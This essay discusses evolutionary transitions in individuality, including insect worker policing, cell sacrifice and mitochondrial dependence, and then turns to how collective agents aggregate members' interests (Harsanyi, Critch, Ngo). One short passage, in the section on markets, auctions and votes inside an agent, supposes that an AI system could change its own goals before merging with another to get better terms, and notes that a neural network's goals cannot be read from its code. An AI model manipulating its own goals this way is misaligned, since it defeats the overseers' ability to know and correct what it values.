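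One proposed answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings do this at first. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes a scaffold as separate patches with limited resources and little movement between them. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* uses the example of reeds in a pond. Suppose bacteria form a mat around each reed, and the gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart. If one mat collapses and a few cells from a neighbouring mat settle on the bare reed, the neighbouring mat has in effect reproduced, although its cells have evolved nothing for that purpose.

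Bourrat and colleagues discuss a mathematical model of this process. A single cell founds each patch, and its descendants eat the food there. After a fixed time, the surviving cells spread to new patches, and patches with more survivors found more new ones. If cells spread every ten days, for example, a strain that eats all its food by day four will mostly have starved by day ten. A slower strain will still have many living cells, so it founds more patches, and slower growth spreads through the population. Rarer mutations can later produce cells that don't spread to new patches but help other cells do so, which is a simple division between body cells and reproductive cells.

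To become an individual, a group has to do for itself what its surroundings once did for it. The genetic switch in *Pseudomonas* is a partial example. The early lines depended on the right mutation occurring at the right time, while the line with the switch could produce the next stage quickly and repeatedly. That line still depended on the experimenters to keep it in its own tube and to pick the founder of each new mat. Snowflake yeast are further along in one respect, since their clusters break into daughter clusters without help.

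A living thing can also be a scaffold. A host animal keeps its bacteria apart from those in other hosts, and when the host dies, the bacteria lose their home. *Individuality Through Ecology* suggests studying egalitarian transitions this way, with one partner as the scaffold for the other. But almost all experiments and models of scaffolding so far have dealt with relatives, so the idea has been tested much less on unlike partners, such as hosts and bacteria, or the people and AI systems in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*.

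## What evolution does to the parts, and whether people should want it

A human liver cell can't live alone as its single-celled ancestors did, and no new body will grow from it. Parts have lost similar abilities in every evolutionary transition that produced a larger individual. How the parts lost these abilities matters to anyone who thinks a body or a beehive is a good model for a society.

### Bees that eat their sisters' eggs

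Honeybee workers are females that can't mate, but they can still lay eggs, and unfertilised bee eggs develop into males. Yet only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. One explanation is that workers destroy one another's eggs, which Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) tested in *Worker policing in the honeybee*. After 24 hours in the test colonies, only 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs had survived, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs.

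While policing, workers removed more than half of the queen's eggs that researchers had moved with forceps. *Data from: Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that when nobody handled the eggs, workers removed only 4.1% of the queen's eggs from worker cells by mistake, and 9.6% from the larger cells in which males grow. The queen soon refilled most of the empty cells.

Relatedness could explain why honeybee workers eat other workers' eggs. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to her brothers, who are the queen's sons. Her relatedness to her sisters' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. With one male it is 0.375, so nephews are closer kin than brothers, but with ten it averages only 0.15. A worker in a colony whose queen mated with ten males would pass on the most copies of her genes by laying eggs herself, but she does better when the queen lays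 than when another worker does. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a gene that makes workers eat other workers' eggs can spread.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), calculated what would happen without policing. A worker who starts laying replaces some of the colony's other males with her sons, but the colony loses her labour and rears fewer young. The more workers lay, the smaller each one's share of the males and the greater the loss of labour. In large colonies, the costs and benefits balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

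(1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the relatedness among workers. For honeybees r is about 0.3, so 54% of workers should lay. In species whose queens mate once, r is 0.75 and the share is 14%. Kinship alone therefore can't explain why almost no honeybee workers lay eggs.

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. They measured policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. Five of the ten species show the range:

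| | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

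Across all ten species, fewer workers were ready to lay where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). In colonies with a queen, higher relatedness went with more laying. But in colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, more closely related workers laid less, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

Policing seems to strongly deter honeybee and common wasp workers from laying eggs. It less clearly deters Norwegian wasps, since about as many workers are ready to lay with a queen as without one. Ten species is also a small sample, and a colony that has lost its queen differs from a normal one in more than its policing.

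Biologists disagree about how much relatedness explains policing. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) emphasises instead that a colony works more efficiently when its workers don't lay eggs. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* police eggs in large colonies but not in new ones, although their relatedness is the same in both. Efficiency doesn't easily explain this either, because worker reproduction would harm a new colony the most. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that policing has several benefits but defend the role of relatedness. In a comparison of 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons made up 14% of males where workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, and only 0.14% where the reverse was true.

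Honeybee policing destroys the egg and leaves the worker who laid it unharmed, but it has a larger effect over generations. *When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) showed that policing can remove the incentive to act selfishly. If nearly all the workers' eggs die, workers who don't lay pass on more copies of their genes by helping, and eventually few workers try to lay. The lack of visible conflict in such a colony doesn't mean that the workers had nothing to gain by laying, as colonies without a queen show.

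Workers also control what their younger sisters become. Almost any female honeybee larva could develop into a queen with enough of the right food, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about half would do so if they could choose. Adult workers feed most of them too little, and only about 0.01% become queens. *Melipona* larvae all grow in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't control them this way. Far too many become queens, and the workers kill the surplus.

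Some insects still evade policing. Parasitic workers of the Cape honeybee lay eggs that other workers don't remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that has been eating their eggs.

### Cells that stop reproducing and cells that die

A body controls reproduction among its cells much more strictly than most insect colonies do among their members. The green alga *Volvox carteri*, a simple example, is a hollow sphere of about 2,000 small cells that swim and about 16 large ones that reproduce. The small cells die once the young spheres have left. But when a mutation disables a gene called *regA*, the small cells swim for a while and then grow and divide like the large ones. Normally, *regA* suppresses their ability to reproduce.

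Early in development, a mammal embryo sets aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. From then on, a mutation in a skin cell can spread within one body but can't reach the next generation. A cell lineage therefore gains less by multiplying in ways that harm the body, and every skin cell's lineage ends when the body dies, if not before.

Some cells die much sooner. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* produces 1,090 body cells by adulthood, and 131 of them self-destruct at predictable times. Worms with mutations that disable this process keep the extra cells and look nearly normal in the laboratory, so most of these deaths aren't necessary for the worm's survival there. The deaths may matter more in the wild, but the example is a reason not to assume that a whole sacrifices its parts only when it needs to.

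Many mammalian cells kill themselves unless they keep receiving certain chemical signals from other cells. In parts of the developing nervous system, about half of the neurons die this way because they don't get enough of these signals. This is a drastic binding mechanism, since a cell that strays from its proper place can die even if it has plenty of food and nothing attacks it.

Parts can also die for a group they joined only hours earlier. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* spends most of its life as separate amoebae that eat bacteria. When the bacteria run out, tens of thousands of amoebae crawl together and build a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About a fifth of them die to form the stalk, which helps the spores reach new food. Because the amoebae gather from their surroundings, a group may contain unrelated strains, and when researchers mix strains, some contribute less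 than their share to the stalk. Every amoeba in the group could have lived alone if it had found food, so being able to live independently doesn't protect a part from being sacrificed.

Mitochondria have lost independence by losing genes. Their bacterial ancestors probably had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37, of which 13 code for proteins. A mitochondrion needs about a thousand other proteins, which the cell makes using genes in its nucleus. Some of the missing genes moved to the nucleus, and others disappeared once the cell supplied what they had provided. The loss makes mitochondria dependent on the cell and leaves them with fewer genes that could evolve in ways that harm it.

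Some conflict remains between mitochondria and the organisms they live in, even after more than a billion years of partnership. In many plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant making pollen can therefore spread if it helps the plant make even slightly more seeds. Such mutations are common enough that plant breeders use them.

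### Cells with fewer kinds of parts

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea predicted that parts would generally become simpler as wholes took over jobs such as feeding, defence and reproduction. In *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity* (2002), he tested this by counting the kinds of structures inside the cells of animals, land plants and protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The animal and plant cells had significantly fewer kinds than the protists. He suggested that selection for economy removes structures a cell no longer needs.

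McShea sees this as part of a wider pattern. In *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2015), he describes organisms gaining levels of organisation and more kinds of parts at the level just below the whole, while the parts at the lowest level lose internal variety. For example, a human body has more than 200 types of cell, each simpler than many protists.

The count is meant to indicate how many different things a cell can do. *Parts as proxies* (2014) gives a reason to expect the two to go together, but notes that it isn't always clear what should count as a part. Another difficulty is that today's protists are not the ancestors of animals. They have had just as long to evolve, and some may have gained structures that the common ancestor never had. McShea found the difference one would expect if body cells had lost parts, but comparing living species can't show how much each lineage changed.

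On the Musing Mind podcast, Oshan Jarow asked Levin whether this "complexity drain" could also happen to people who become part of larger systems. Levin thought the trend went the other way, because evolution relies on competent parts and tends to make them more capable. An eye, for example, doesn't become worse at being an eye. But he also called body cells "dumbed down" compared with free-living ones, and likened them to laboratory rats that would soon die in the wild.

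These remarks are compatible if one distinguishes skill from range. A cell in the retina responds to light far better than an amoeba does, but it can't hunt, flee or find a new home. McShea's count is closer to a measure of range. Range seems more relevant to the agency of a part, because a part that can do only one job, however well, can do little if the whole no longer needs that job.

### Why the parts seldom go back

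Once parts have adapted to a group, leaving can make them worse off even if the group no longer benefits them as it once did. Suppose conditions change so that a cell would do 20% better alone than in its group. Suppose also that certain mutations each improve a cell's success in the group by 5% but reduce its success alone by 10%. Selection favours these mutations as long as cells live in groups. A cell with one of them would still do slightly better alone (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) than in the group (1.05), but a cell with two would do worse alone (0.97) than in the group (1.10).

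Biologists call this a ratchet. The early cell death that evolved in snowflake yeast could work this way, since it helps a cluster produce smaller offspring but only harms a cell living alone. The algae that stayed multicellular for four years after their predators were gone may be another example, but four years is a short time and the experiment doesn't show what kept them together.

If a cell needed three repairs before it could live alone, and each happened in one division out of a hundred million, all three would happen together in only one division out of 10²⁴. The odds are much better if each repair is useful by itself. Losing whole genes makes a return to living alone even harder, because no simple mutation restores a deleted gene, and a mitochondrion would have to recover hundreds of them.

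Whether parts can return to living alone seems to depend mostly on how much they have lost. Sweat bees have gone back from social to solitary nesting several times, and in many social species of sweat bee the workers can still mate and lay eggs. Biologists know of no such return among honeybees or ants. Some ant species have lost their workers, but they live as parasites in other ants' colonies. A venereal cancer of dogs has spread from dog to dog for thousands of years, but its cells have never lived outside dogs. In both cases, the descendants of a part or of a whole colony became independent of one group only by depending on another.

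### What the parts get in return

Whatever the parts lose by joining a larger individual, they also escape some of the dangers of free life. Most amoebae starve or get eaten. A liver cell receives food and oxygen through the blood, lives at a steady temperature and has an immune system to protect it. Honeybees survive the winter by clustering for warmth, and no worker could survive it alone.

Parts can also gain through their relatives. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* models what happens when a worker becomes sterile. She can gain brothers and nephews, because sons of the queen and of other workers replace the sons she would have had. The model also allows for sterility that harms her relatives, for example by making her work less efficiently.

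This kind of gain explains why sterility can evolve, but it doesn't mean the bee is better off by her own standards. Those standards, if she has any, presumably concern warmth, food and safety rather than how many offspring her relatives have. A gene that made an animal work itself to death could spread in the same way if it helped enough relatives. So we can't use inclusive fitness, which counts reproductive success through relatives as well as an individual's own, to tell whether a group's goals conflict with those of its parts.

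Partnerships that leave both sides independent are better evidence that parts can cooperate without losing their agency. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but they prefer to cheat by eating the clients' mucus. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, clients avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to others, and chase cleaners that cheat them, after which the cleaners eat less mucus. The clients enforce cooperation partly through their ability to leave, and neither species has lost the ability to reproduce by itself.

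Ratnieks and Wenseleers also point out that coercion usually increases inequality in insect colonies, because it reserves reproduction for a few, but often promotes fairness among unrelated people by deterring exploitation. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, people cooperated more where they were more willing to punish those who didn't. Policing cheats is therefore not enough to make a human society resemble an insect colony, and what the rules require and who can change them matter much more.

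### What follows for societies

Michael Levin's view that evolution's binding mechanisms might be wrong for societies can be set out as an argument with two premises.

The first is that natural selection keeps whatever arrangements get reproduced, however much they harm the parts. The evidence above supports this. Harm to the parts affects selection only through its effects on reproduction. A body that damaged too many of its cells would die, for example, and a worker's sacrifice must help her relatives enough for the behaviour to persist. But if two arrangements leave equally many descendants and one is much worse for the parts, selection does not favour the less harmful one.

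The second premise is that people have interests that cells may lack. People make plans for their lives, object to the roles others give them and suffer when they can't leave. A cell presumably can't resent being part of the skin. Levin is less sure than most biologists that cells have no inner life, because he suspects that consciousness comes in degrees and is very widespread. But the argument holds even if cells do have interests, because bodies would then be treating them badly on an enormous scale, and that wouldn't be a reason to run a society like a body.

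If both premises are true, the fact that a mechanism holds bodies together isn't a reason for people to adopt it. People can still study evolution's mechanisms and may find some of them useful, but each would need a separate argument that it is good for the members. This conclusion seems right. It doesn't imply that natural mechanisms are bad, since being natural isn't a reason to reject a mechanism either.

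Evolution has had billions of years to test ways of cooperating, whereas political theorists have had a few thousand. That is a good reason to think that evolution's mechanisms work, in the sense that the wholes persist, and an engineer who wants to hold many parts together should look at bodies. But evolution didn't test whether the parts had good lives, so its record gives a voter little reason to accept the same arrangement. The same is true of Simon Levin's hope of taking multicellularity to a higher level. This doesn't refute him, but he would have to show that the members of such a society would benefit, and the success of multicellular life doesn't show that.

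### Whether extreme collectivism always makes members disposable

Michael Levin claims that people who lose their identities in "massive collectivism" always become disposable. This is a claim about history, so it can be tested against historical cases. Levin was born in the Soviet Union, and he told Musing Mind that connecting everybody "to the same level" had gone even worse there than attempts to base social policy on evolution had elsewhere.

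Some of the worst events of the twentieth century fit his claim. Millions of people starved in the Soviet Union in 1932–33 after the state forced peasants onto collective farms, and tens of millions starved in China during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62. Both governments kept exporting grain while people were dying. They were pursuing rapid industrialisation, and few collective goals have more clearly left out the welfare of the members.

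Terrible examples alone don't show that collectives always treat their members as disposable, and at least two demanding kinds of community did not. The Hutterites, a Christian group that began in the sixteenth century, own almost everything in common and expect members to give up much of their individuality, yet their colonies look after people who are too old or ill to work. Early Israeli kibbutzim pooled their members' earnings and often raised their children in communal houses. Life in either could be stifling, and many people left.

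Levin could reply that these communities are too small to count as "massive", or that their members kept too much of their identities. The first reply is somewhat plausible, because in a community of a few hundred people everyone knows who would be sacrificed, but it changes the claim into one about size. The second reply could make the claim true by definition, if the only accepted evidence of lost identity is that the group treats its members as disposable. A fair test would separately measure how much identity people give up and how the group treats them, and would include the groups in which nothing terrible happened.

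People can also be disposable without collectivism. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, owners worked enslaved people to death and bought others to replace them. The enslaved people hadn't merged their identities with the plantation. They were disposable because their owners had almost total power over them and profited from replacing them cheaply.

This suggests a different explanation of the Soviet and Chinese famines. Levin himself told Musing Mind that some of the worst human behaviour comes out when people have power over other people. If that is what went wrong, the danger comes less from the blurring of identities than from rulers whom nobody can refuse or remove. The remedy would then be institutions that limit control over members, rather than keeping people distinct from the group. The famines fit this explanation at least as well as the other, since peasants who hid grain from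 collectors were plainly still aware of their own interests.

So the evidence supports a weaker claim, that large collectives with unchecked power over people who can't leave are very dangerous to those people. That is still a serious warning, but it doesn't follow from how gap junctions affect cells.

### Whether people are already becoming parts

If human societies are turning into individuals, people may be losing independence without anyone choosing it. The biologist Stephen Stearns raised the possibility of such a transition in the title of a 2007 paper, *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition from Individual to Group?* Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood have since argued that the transition is under way and that culture is driving it.

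In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), Waring and Wood claim that culture now adapts people to their surroundings faster than genes can, and does so mainly through organised groups. They infer that humans are coming to rely on cultural rather than genetic inheritance, and that this change also involves a transition from the individual to the cultural group. They developed the idea in *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025). For example, where there are hospitals, caesarean sections often save mothers and babies who would once have died in a difficult birth, so survival depends less on the mother's anatomy and more on the society she lives in.

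Human societies, however, do not appear to meet West and colleagues' two conditions for a transition. Very few people could feed themselves for long without skills and tools that came from someone else, but they don't have to depend on one particular group. A migrant can move to another country and raise children there, whereas a liver cell can't move to another body and have descendants in it. Human societies also have plenty of internal conflict, and none has a permanent caste that does all the reproducing.

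Waring and Wood could fairly answer that these conditions were written for genetic transitions, and that a cultural one would look different. For example, a society could reproduce by passing on its laws and institutions, even if its members came from everywhere. That is possible, but the step from a change in inheritance to a change in individuality is the weakest in their argument. Culture could become far more important than genes while useful practices spread from person to person. Vaccination reached nearly every country because people copied it, without vaccinating countries having to replace the others.

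To show that a transition is happening, researchers would therefore have to separate copying from competition between groups. They could check whether institutions spread mainly because the groups that have them last longer and found similar groups, or because outsiders adopt them. They could also measure how much of the difference in people's survival and number of children depends on which group they belong to, and whether that share is growing. Even a growing share would be ambiguous while people can change groups. It would be much more convincing if migrants increasingly did badly outside the society that raised them, because cells depend on their organism in roughly this way.

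## When a collective agent can serve every member

People who design an institution can require it to respect what its members want, which natural selection can't do. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a few requirements of this kind almost completely determine what a rational group may want.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem concerns agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. For example, someone who gives no cake a utility of 0, half a cake 20 and a whole cake 30 prefers half a cake for certain to an even chance of a whole cake or none, which has an expected utility of 15.

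Suppose that all the members of a group maximise expected utility, that the group does too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group meets the Pareto condition, so it prefers an option whenever all its members do, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

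W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

(It can also include a constant, which doesn't affect the group's choices.) If the group must prefer any option that helps one member and hurts nobody, every weight is positive.

The proof has two steps. First, the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, so its expected utility can depend only on theirs. Second, expected utilities are averages, so a coin toss between two options has a value halfway between the values of the options, both for each member and for the group. This is always true only if the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of its members', possibly plus a constant.

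It follows that such a group can't have goals unrelated to its members' goals. Suppose a charity's members don't care whether its name survives. If two plans are equally good for every member and only one keeps the name, the charity must be indifferent between them. If it would give something up to keep the name, one of Harsanyi's assumptions must be false. The company whose three worker-owners vote on premises violates the Pareto condition, for instance, because it chooses a sacrifice that all three oppose. The two brands that keep redesigning their packaging have no consistent objective as a pair, so together they aren't maximising anything.

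The theorem still allows the weighted sum to be a goal that no member represents. In the earlier example, neither producer knows the total cost, although it is just the sum of their separate costs. A weighted sum can also conflict with a member's goals. With equal weights, the group prefers an outcome that gives its two members utilities of 0 and 25 to one that gives them 10 each.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so the group needs some other way to decide how much each member counts. Utilities that come from people's choices between gambles have no natural unit, so doubling all of one member's utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent. But it would double that member's influence unless the group halved that member's weight.

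### One kidney and two patients

Two patients need the only available kidney, and their claims are equally good. Suppose each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and their utilities have equal weight. Giving the kidney to either patient produces a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin, which gives each an expected utility of ½. The weighted sum is therefore the same whether a coin toss decides who gets the kidney or it goes to the patient with the shorter surname.

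Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but a group that strictly prefers it can't be maximising expected utility, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't be higher than both. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967.

Harsanyi's defenders can answer that the example leaves out how the patients feel about the procedure. If they would resent favouritism, losing a fair toss is a better outcome for them than being passed over, and the toss will have the higher weighted sum. This works only if the members themselves care about fairness, because the group can't care about it on their behalf. A drawback of the answer is that the more details of the procedure count as part of the outcome, the easier it is to describe any group as maximising something.

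In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related worry about indifferent groups. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the last, and they form a group that weighs them equally. If delivering to Alice costs a penny less, the group will send her all the cakes.

Critics replied that Alice and Bob might both be happy with this arrangement. If each is equally likely to be the easier one to supply, each can expect slightly more than half of the cakes. The problem also shrinks if each extra cake matters less to them than the last. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes, sharing ten equally gives a total of about 4.5, while giving all ten to one person gives about 3.2. Ngo agreed with both points but thought that the deal would fail in practice. Each would have a reason to lie during the bargaining, and whoever learned they would get no cake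 would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's members agree about probabilities, but Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives an example in which the members disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon receive a cake, which it can split between them or give whole to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to splitting the cake, which gives each of them 20.

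Now suppose Alice and Bob form a single expected-utility maximiser that weights their utilities equally and uses one shared estimate of the chance of red. Splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, and giving it all to either of them produces 30. The group will therefore split the cake whatever its estimate is, although both members prefer the bet.

Changing the estimate or the weights can't solve the problem in general. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that a group that combines its members' beliefs and, separately, their values can be sure of meeting the Pareto condition only if it takes its beliefs from a single member. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the problem remains even if beliefs and values aren't combined separately. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, a group that maximises expected utility and meets the Pareto condition has to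 copy one member's beliefs and values, and it can't meet stronger versions of the condition at all.

Critch's way out is to give up the shared estimate. He asks what policy a machine should follow if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by his or her own beliefs. He proves that the machine must judge how well an action serves each owner by that owner's beliefs. It must also change the owners' weights as it learns more:

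current weight = starting weight × the probability that the owner gave to what the machine has observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights shift to a ratio of 90 to 10. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake looks green, the robot gives it to Bob, so either way it settles their bet. With fixed weights, the robot could not follow this policy, because it would treat red and green cakes alike. If the owners agree about the probabilities, their weights never change, and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the work, describes the result as an extension of Harsanyi's theorem to people with different prior beliefs.

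Over a longer period the weights can become very unequal. Suppose that Alice thinks each day has a 60% chance of rain, that Bob thinks 50%, and that they begin with equal weights. If it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, Alice's weight is about 7.5 times Bob's. If it rains on 180 of the first 300, it is about 420 times Bob's. Bob accepted these terms because he expected his forecasts to be more accurate than Alice's. They were only slightly worse, but he has lost nearly all his influence over the machine, including on matters that have nothing to do with rain.

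I doubt that the cake bet serves both owners, since they can't both be right about the colour. Whatever the true chance of red is, they get 30 between them from the bet instead of 40 from splitting, so at least one does worse on average. If the chance is 50%, both do worse, averaging 15 each instead of 20. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" because the two people want the same policy only for incompatible reasons. I think this is a good reason to apply the Pareto condition less strictly when members disagree about facts.

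Critch assumes that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen something that Alice hadn't, she should learn from him before betting against him. Critch points out that his condition is only a first step toward a fair deal, because a machine that ignored Bob completely would satisfy it. Owners might also misreport their beliefs or preferences to get a better deal, and what each could get without a deal matters too.

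The same mathematics could describe one person who is torn between several outlooks, each combining a view of the facts with a set of values. As evidence accumulated, the person would come to favour one outlook's values. Critch suggests that this might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

### What a theory for every scale would need

A person with conflicting outlooks may work in a department of a company that belongs to a trade association. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit says that nobody has a good mathematical language for agents made up of other agents, and that this is a serious gap in AI safety. He compares this to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moral philosophers each understood parts of a subject that turned out to have a common structure.

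Kulveit first requires the whole and its parts to be the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails because a contract isn't an agent and can't vote in something larger. Second, the objects must be agents, with something like intentions. The language must also be rich enough to describe real situations. For example, a company can have different beliefs from its employees and goals about them, such as making them more loyal.

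He also wants a language that can describe how a whole is kind to its parts. He says some people seem to run something like an internal dictatorship, suppressing many of their own motives. He would rather have desires that cooperate and trust the whole person. A good theory would precisely define the difference between these arrangements, in both minds and states.

Harsanyi's framework meets the first two requirements, because the group and its members all maximise expected utility and a group can be a member of a larger group. But it can represent kindness only as giving more weight to a member's utility. A parent who secretly arranges a grown child's life for the best might give the child's utility enormous weight and still leave the child no say. The weights can't distinguish this parent from one who produces the same results by letting the child decide.

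### Markets, auctions and votes inside an agent

Ngo's proposal, coalitional agency, gives the parts some control. He starts from the problem that a weighted sum requires knowing the members' utilities, and the only general way to find them out is to ask. Members who know how their answers will affect the decision may lie. Ngo therefore looks for procedures in which each member does best by being honest or by following the rules. A familiar example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose.

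He imagines an agent as a set of parts, each a cluster of beliefs and goals that roughly fit together. A prediction market would combine the parts' beliefs. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens, so the price of a contract indicates how likely they think the event is. A part that knows a lot about one subject can specialise in it, and any part that notices a contradiction between two prices can profit by correcting it.

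Choosing actions requires a different mechanism from making predictions. A part can profit by predicting one piece of a complicated plan, but it needs control of every piece to carry the plan out. Ngo suggests an auction in which parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and keep the reward it brings. A part that bids more than the reward it expects should expect a net loss if it wins.

Neither method can settle what the agent should value, since no later event shows which values were right. For that, Ngo favours voting, preferably by random ballot, which draws one vote and adopts its choice. An option with 30% of the votes therefore has a 30% chance of winning. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this random method because it assumes that the same votes always produce the same ranking.

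A random ballot also gives factions some reason to compromise. Suppose two factions of equal size each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. Each expects 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, and gets 0.8 if both vote for the compromise. But a faction that breaks the deal while the other keeps it expects 0.9, so the factions need some way to enforce the agreement. Another weakness, which Ngo mentions, is that factions that can bargain have a reason to start from extreme positions so that they can demand more for giving them up.

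In the finished design, the market prices are the agent's beliefs and the result of the vote is its goal. Ngo thinks that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions together might often arrive at something similar. He takes Critch's result as a sign of this, because Critch's owners bet their influence on what will happen, much as traders bet their money. Ngo presents this as a tentative hypothesis, and nobody has proved it.

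Critics have objected that sensible members would simply merge into one expected-utility maximiser. Critch shows that if the members can choose between policies at random, every policy that can't be improved for one member without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. It therefore seems that any other arrangement could be improved for at least one member without harming the others.

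Ngo replies with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, they will sometimes work against each other. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while considering the other's interests. But that spouse would then have little reason to keep considering them, and the other would be foolish to agree. Keeping some power is worth some inefficiency. This argument seems right for people, who can't inspect each other's motives.

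It may be less true of AI systems. One critic suggested that two of them could merge safely by jointly supervising the construction of a successor and checking its code. Ngo answered that this works only if the system's goals can be read from its code, and a neural network's can't. A system could also change its own goals before the merger to get better terms, just as a child might learn to become truly furious when denied cake.

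Another objection is that coalitions are unstable and may collapse into rule by one member. The members could pick a leader at random and follow that leader's preferences, which would make markets and votes unnecessary. Ngo replied that this would serve the members very poorly. In the example of Alice and Bob's cake, a randomly chosen leader would take the whole cake, so each would expect 15, compared with 20 from sharing. He added that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to lose out to countries that don't.

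The first part of the reply explains why members wouldn't choose to let one member rule. It doesn't show that they could prevent it, since a member who gains enough power doesn't need the others' consent. The second part addresses that danger, but the critic answered that democracies have been widespread only since about the eighteenth century and might lose their advantage if AI could do most people's work.

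### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) offer a more exact model in which the whole and its parts are all agents, and each agent is a probability distribution over outcomes. The model treats the probability an agent gives to an outcome both as the chance that the agent would bring about that outcome if it acted alone and as a measure of how much the agent wants it. A hungry agent, for example, gives a high probability to outcomes in which it eats.

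The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. If Pᵢ is agent i's distribution,

Wᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o)

Logarithms of probabilities are zero or negative, so welfare is best when it is close to zero. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because developers train a language model to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives to real text.

Agents combine by averaging these logarithms, with a weight βᵢ for each. The group's distribution P is

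P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z

where the weights add up to 1 and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities do the same. Statisticians call this a logarithmic pool. The group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the group doesn't maximise it. It produces outcomes at random, with better ones more likely, so it has no difficulty with coin tosses. Two agents who want the same cake equally strongly form a pool that gives it to each of them half the time.

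A member gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher when the group's distribution produces the outcome than when its own does. Lee and colleagues ask when every member can gain at once.

With only two outcomes, A and B, this is impossible. Let xᵢ be the probability that agent i gives to A, and let x be the probability the group gives it. Agent i's gain works out as

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

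The logarithm is positive if the agent favours A and negative if it favours B, so an agent gains only if the group chooses its favourite more often than the agent would alone. But the group's probability of choosing A always lies between those of its two members. If one agent gives A a probability of 60% and the other gives it 90%, a group that weights them equally gives A about 79%. The first agent's expected welfare rises by 0.08 and the second's falls by 0.25. If the two agents favour different outcomes, the group chooses each agent's favourite less often than that agent would alone, so both lose.

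A third outcome makes mutual gains possible, because the group can avoid what either member strongly dislikes. Suppose that two friends are choosing between a restaurant, a concert and a football match. Both usually prefer the restaurant. The first sometimes likes a concert and can hardly bear football, and the second is the opposite. In numbers that follow Lee and colleagues' construction, the choices are:

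| Who decides | Restaurant | Concert | Match | First friend's expected welfare | Second friend's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 | −0.79 |
| Second friend | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.79 | −0.33 |
| One of them, chosen at random | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 | −0.56 |
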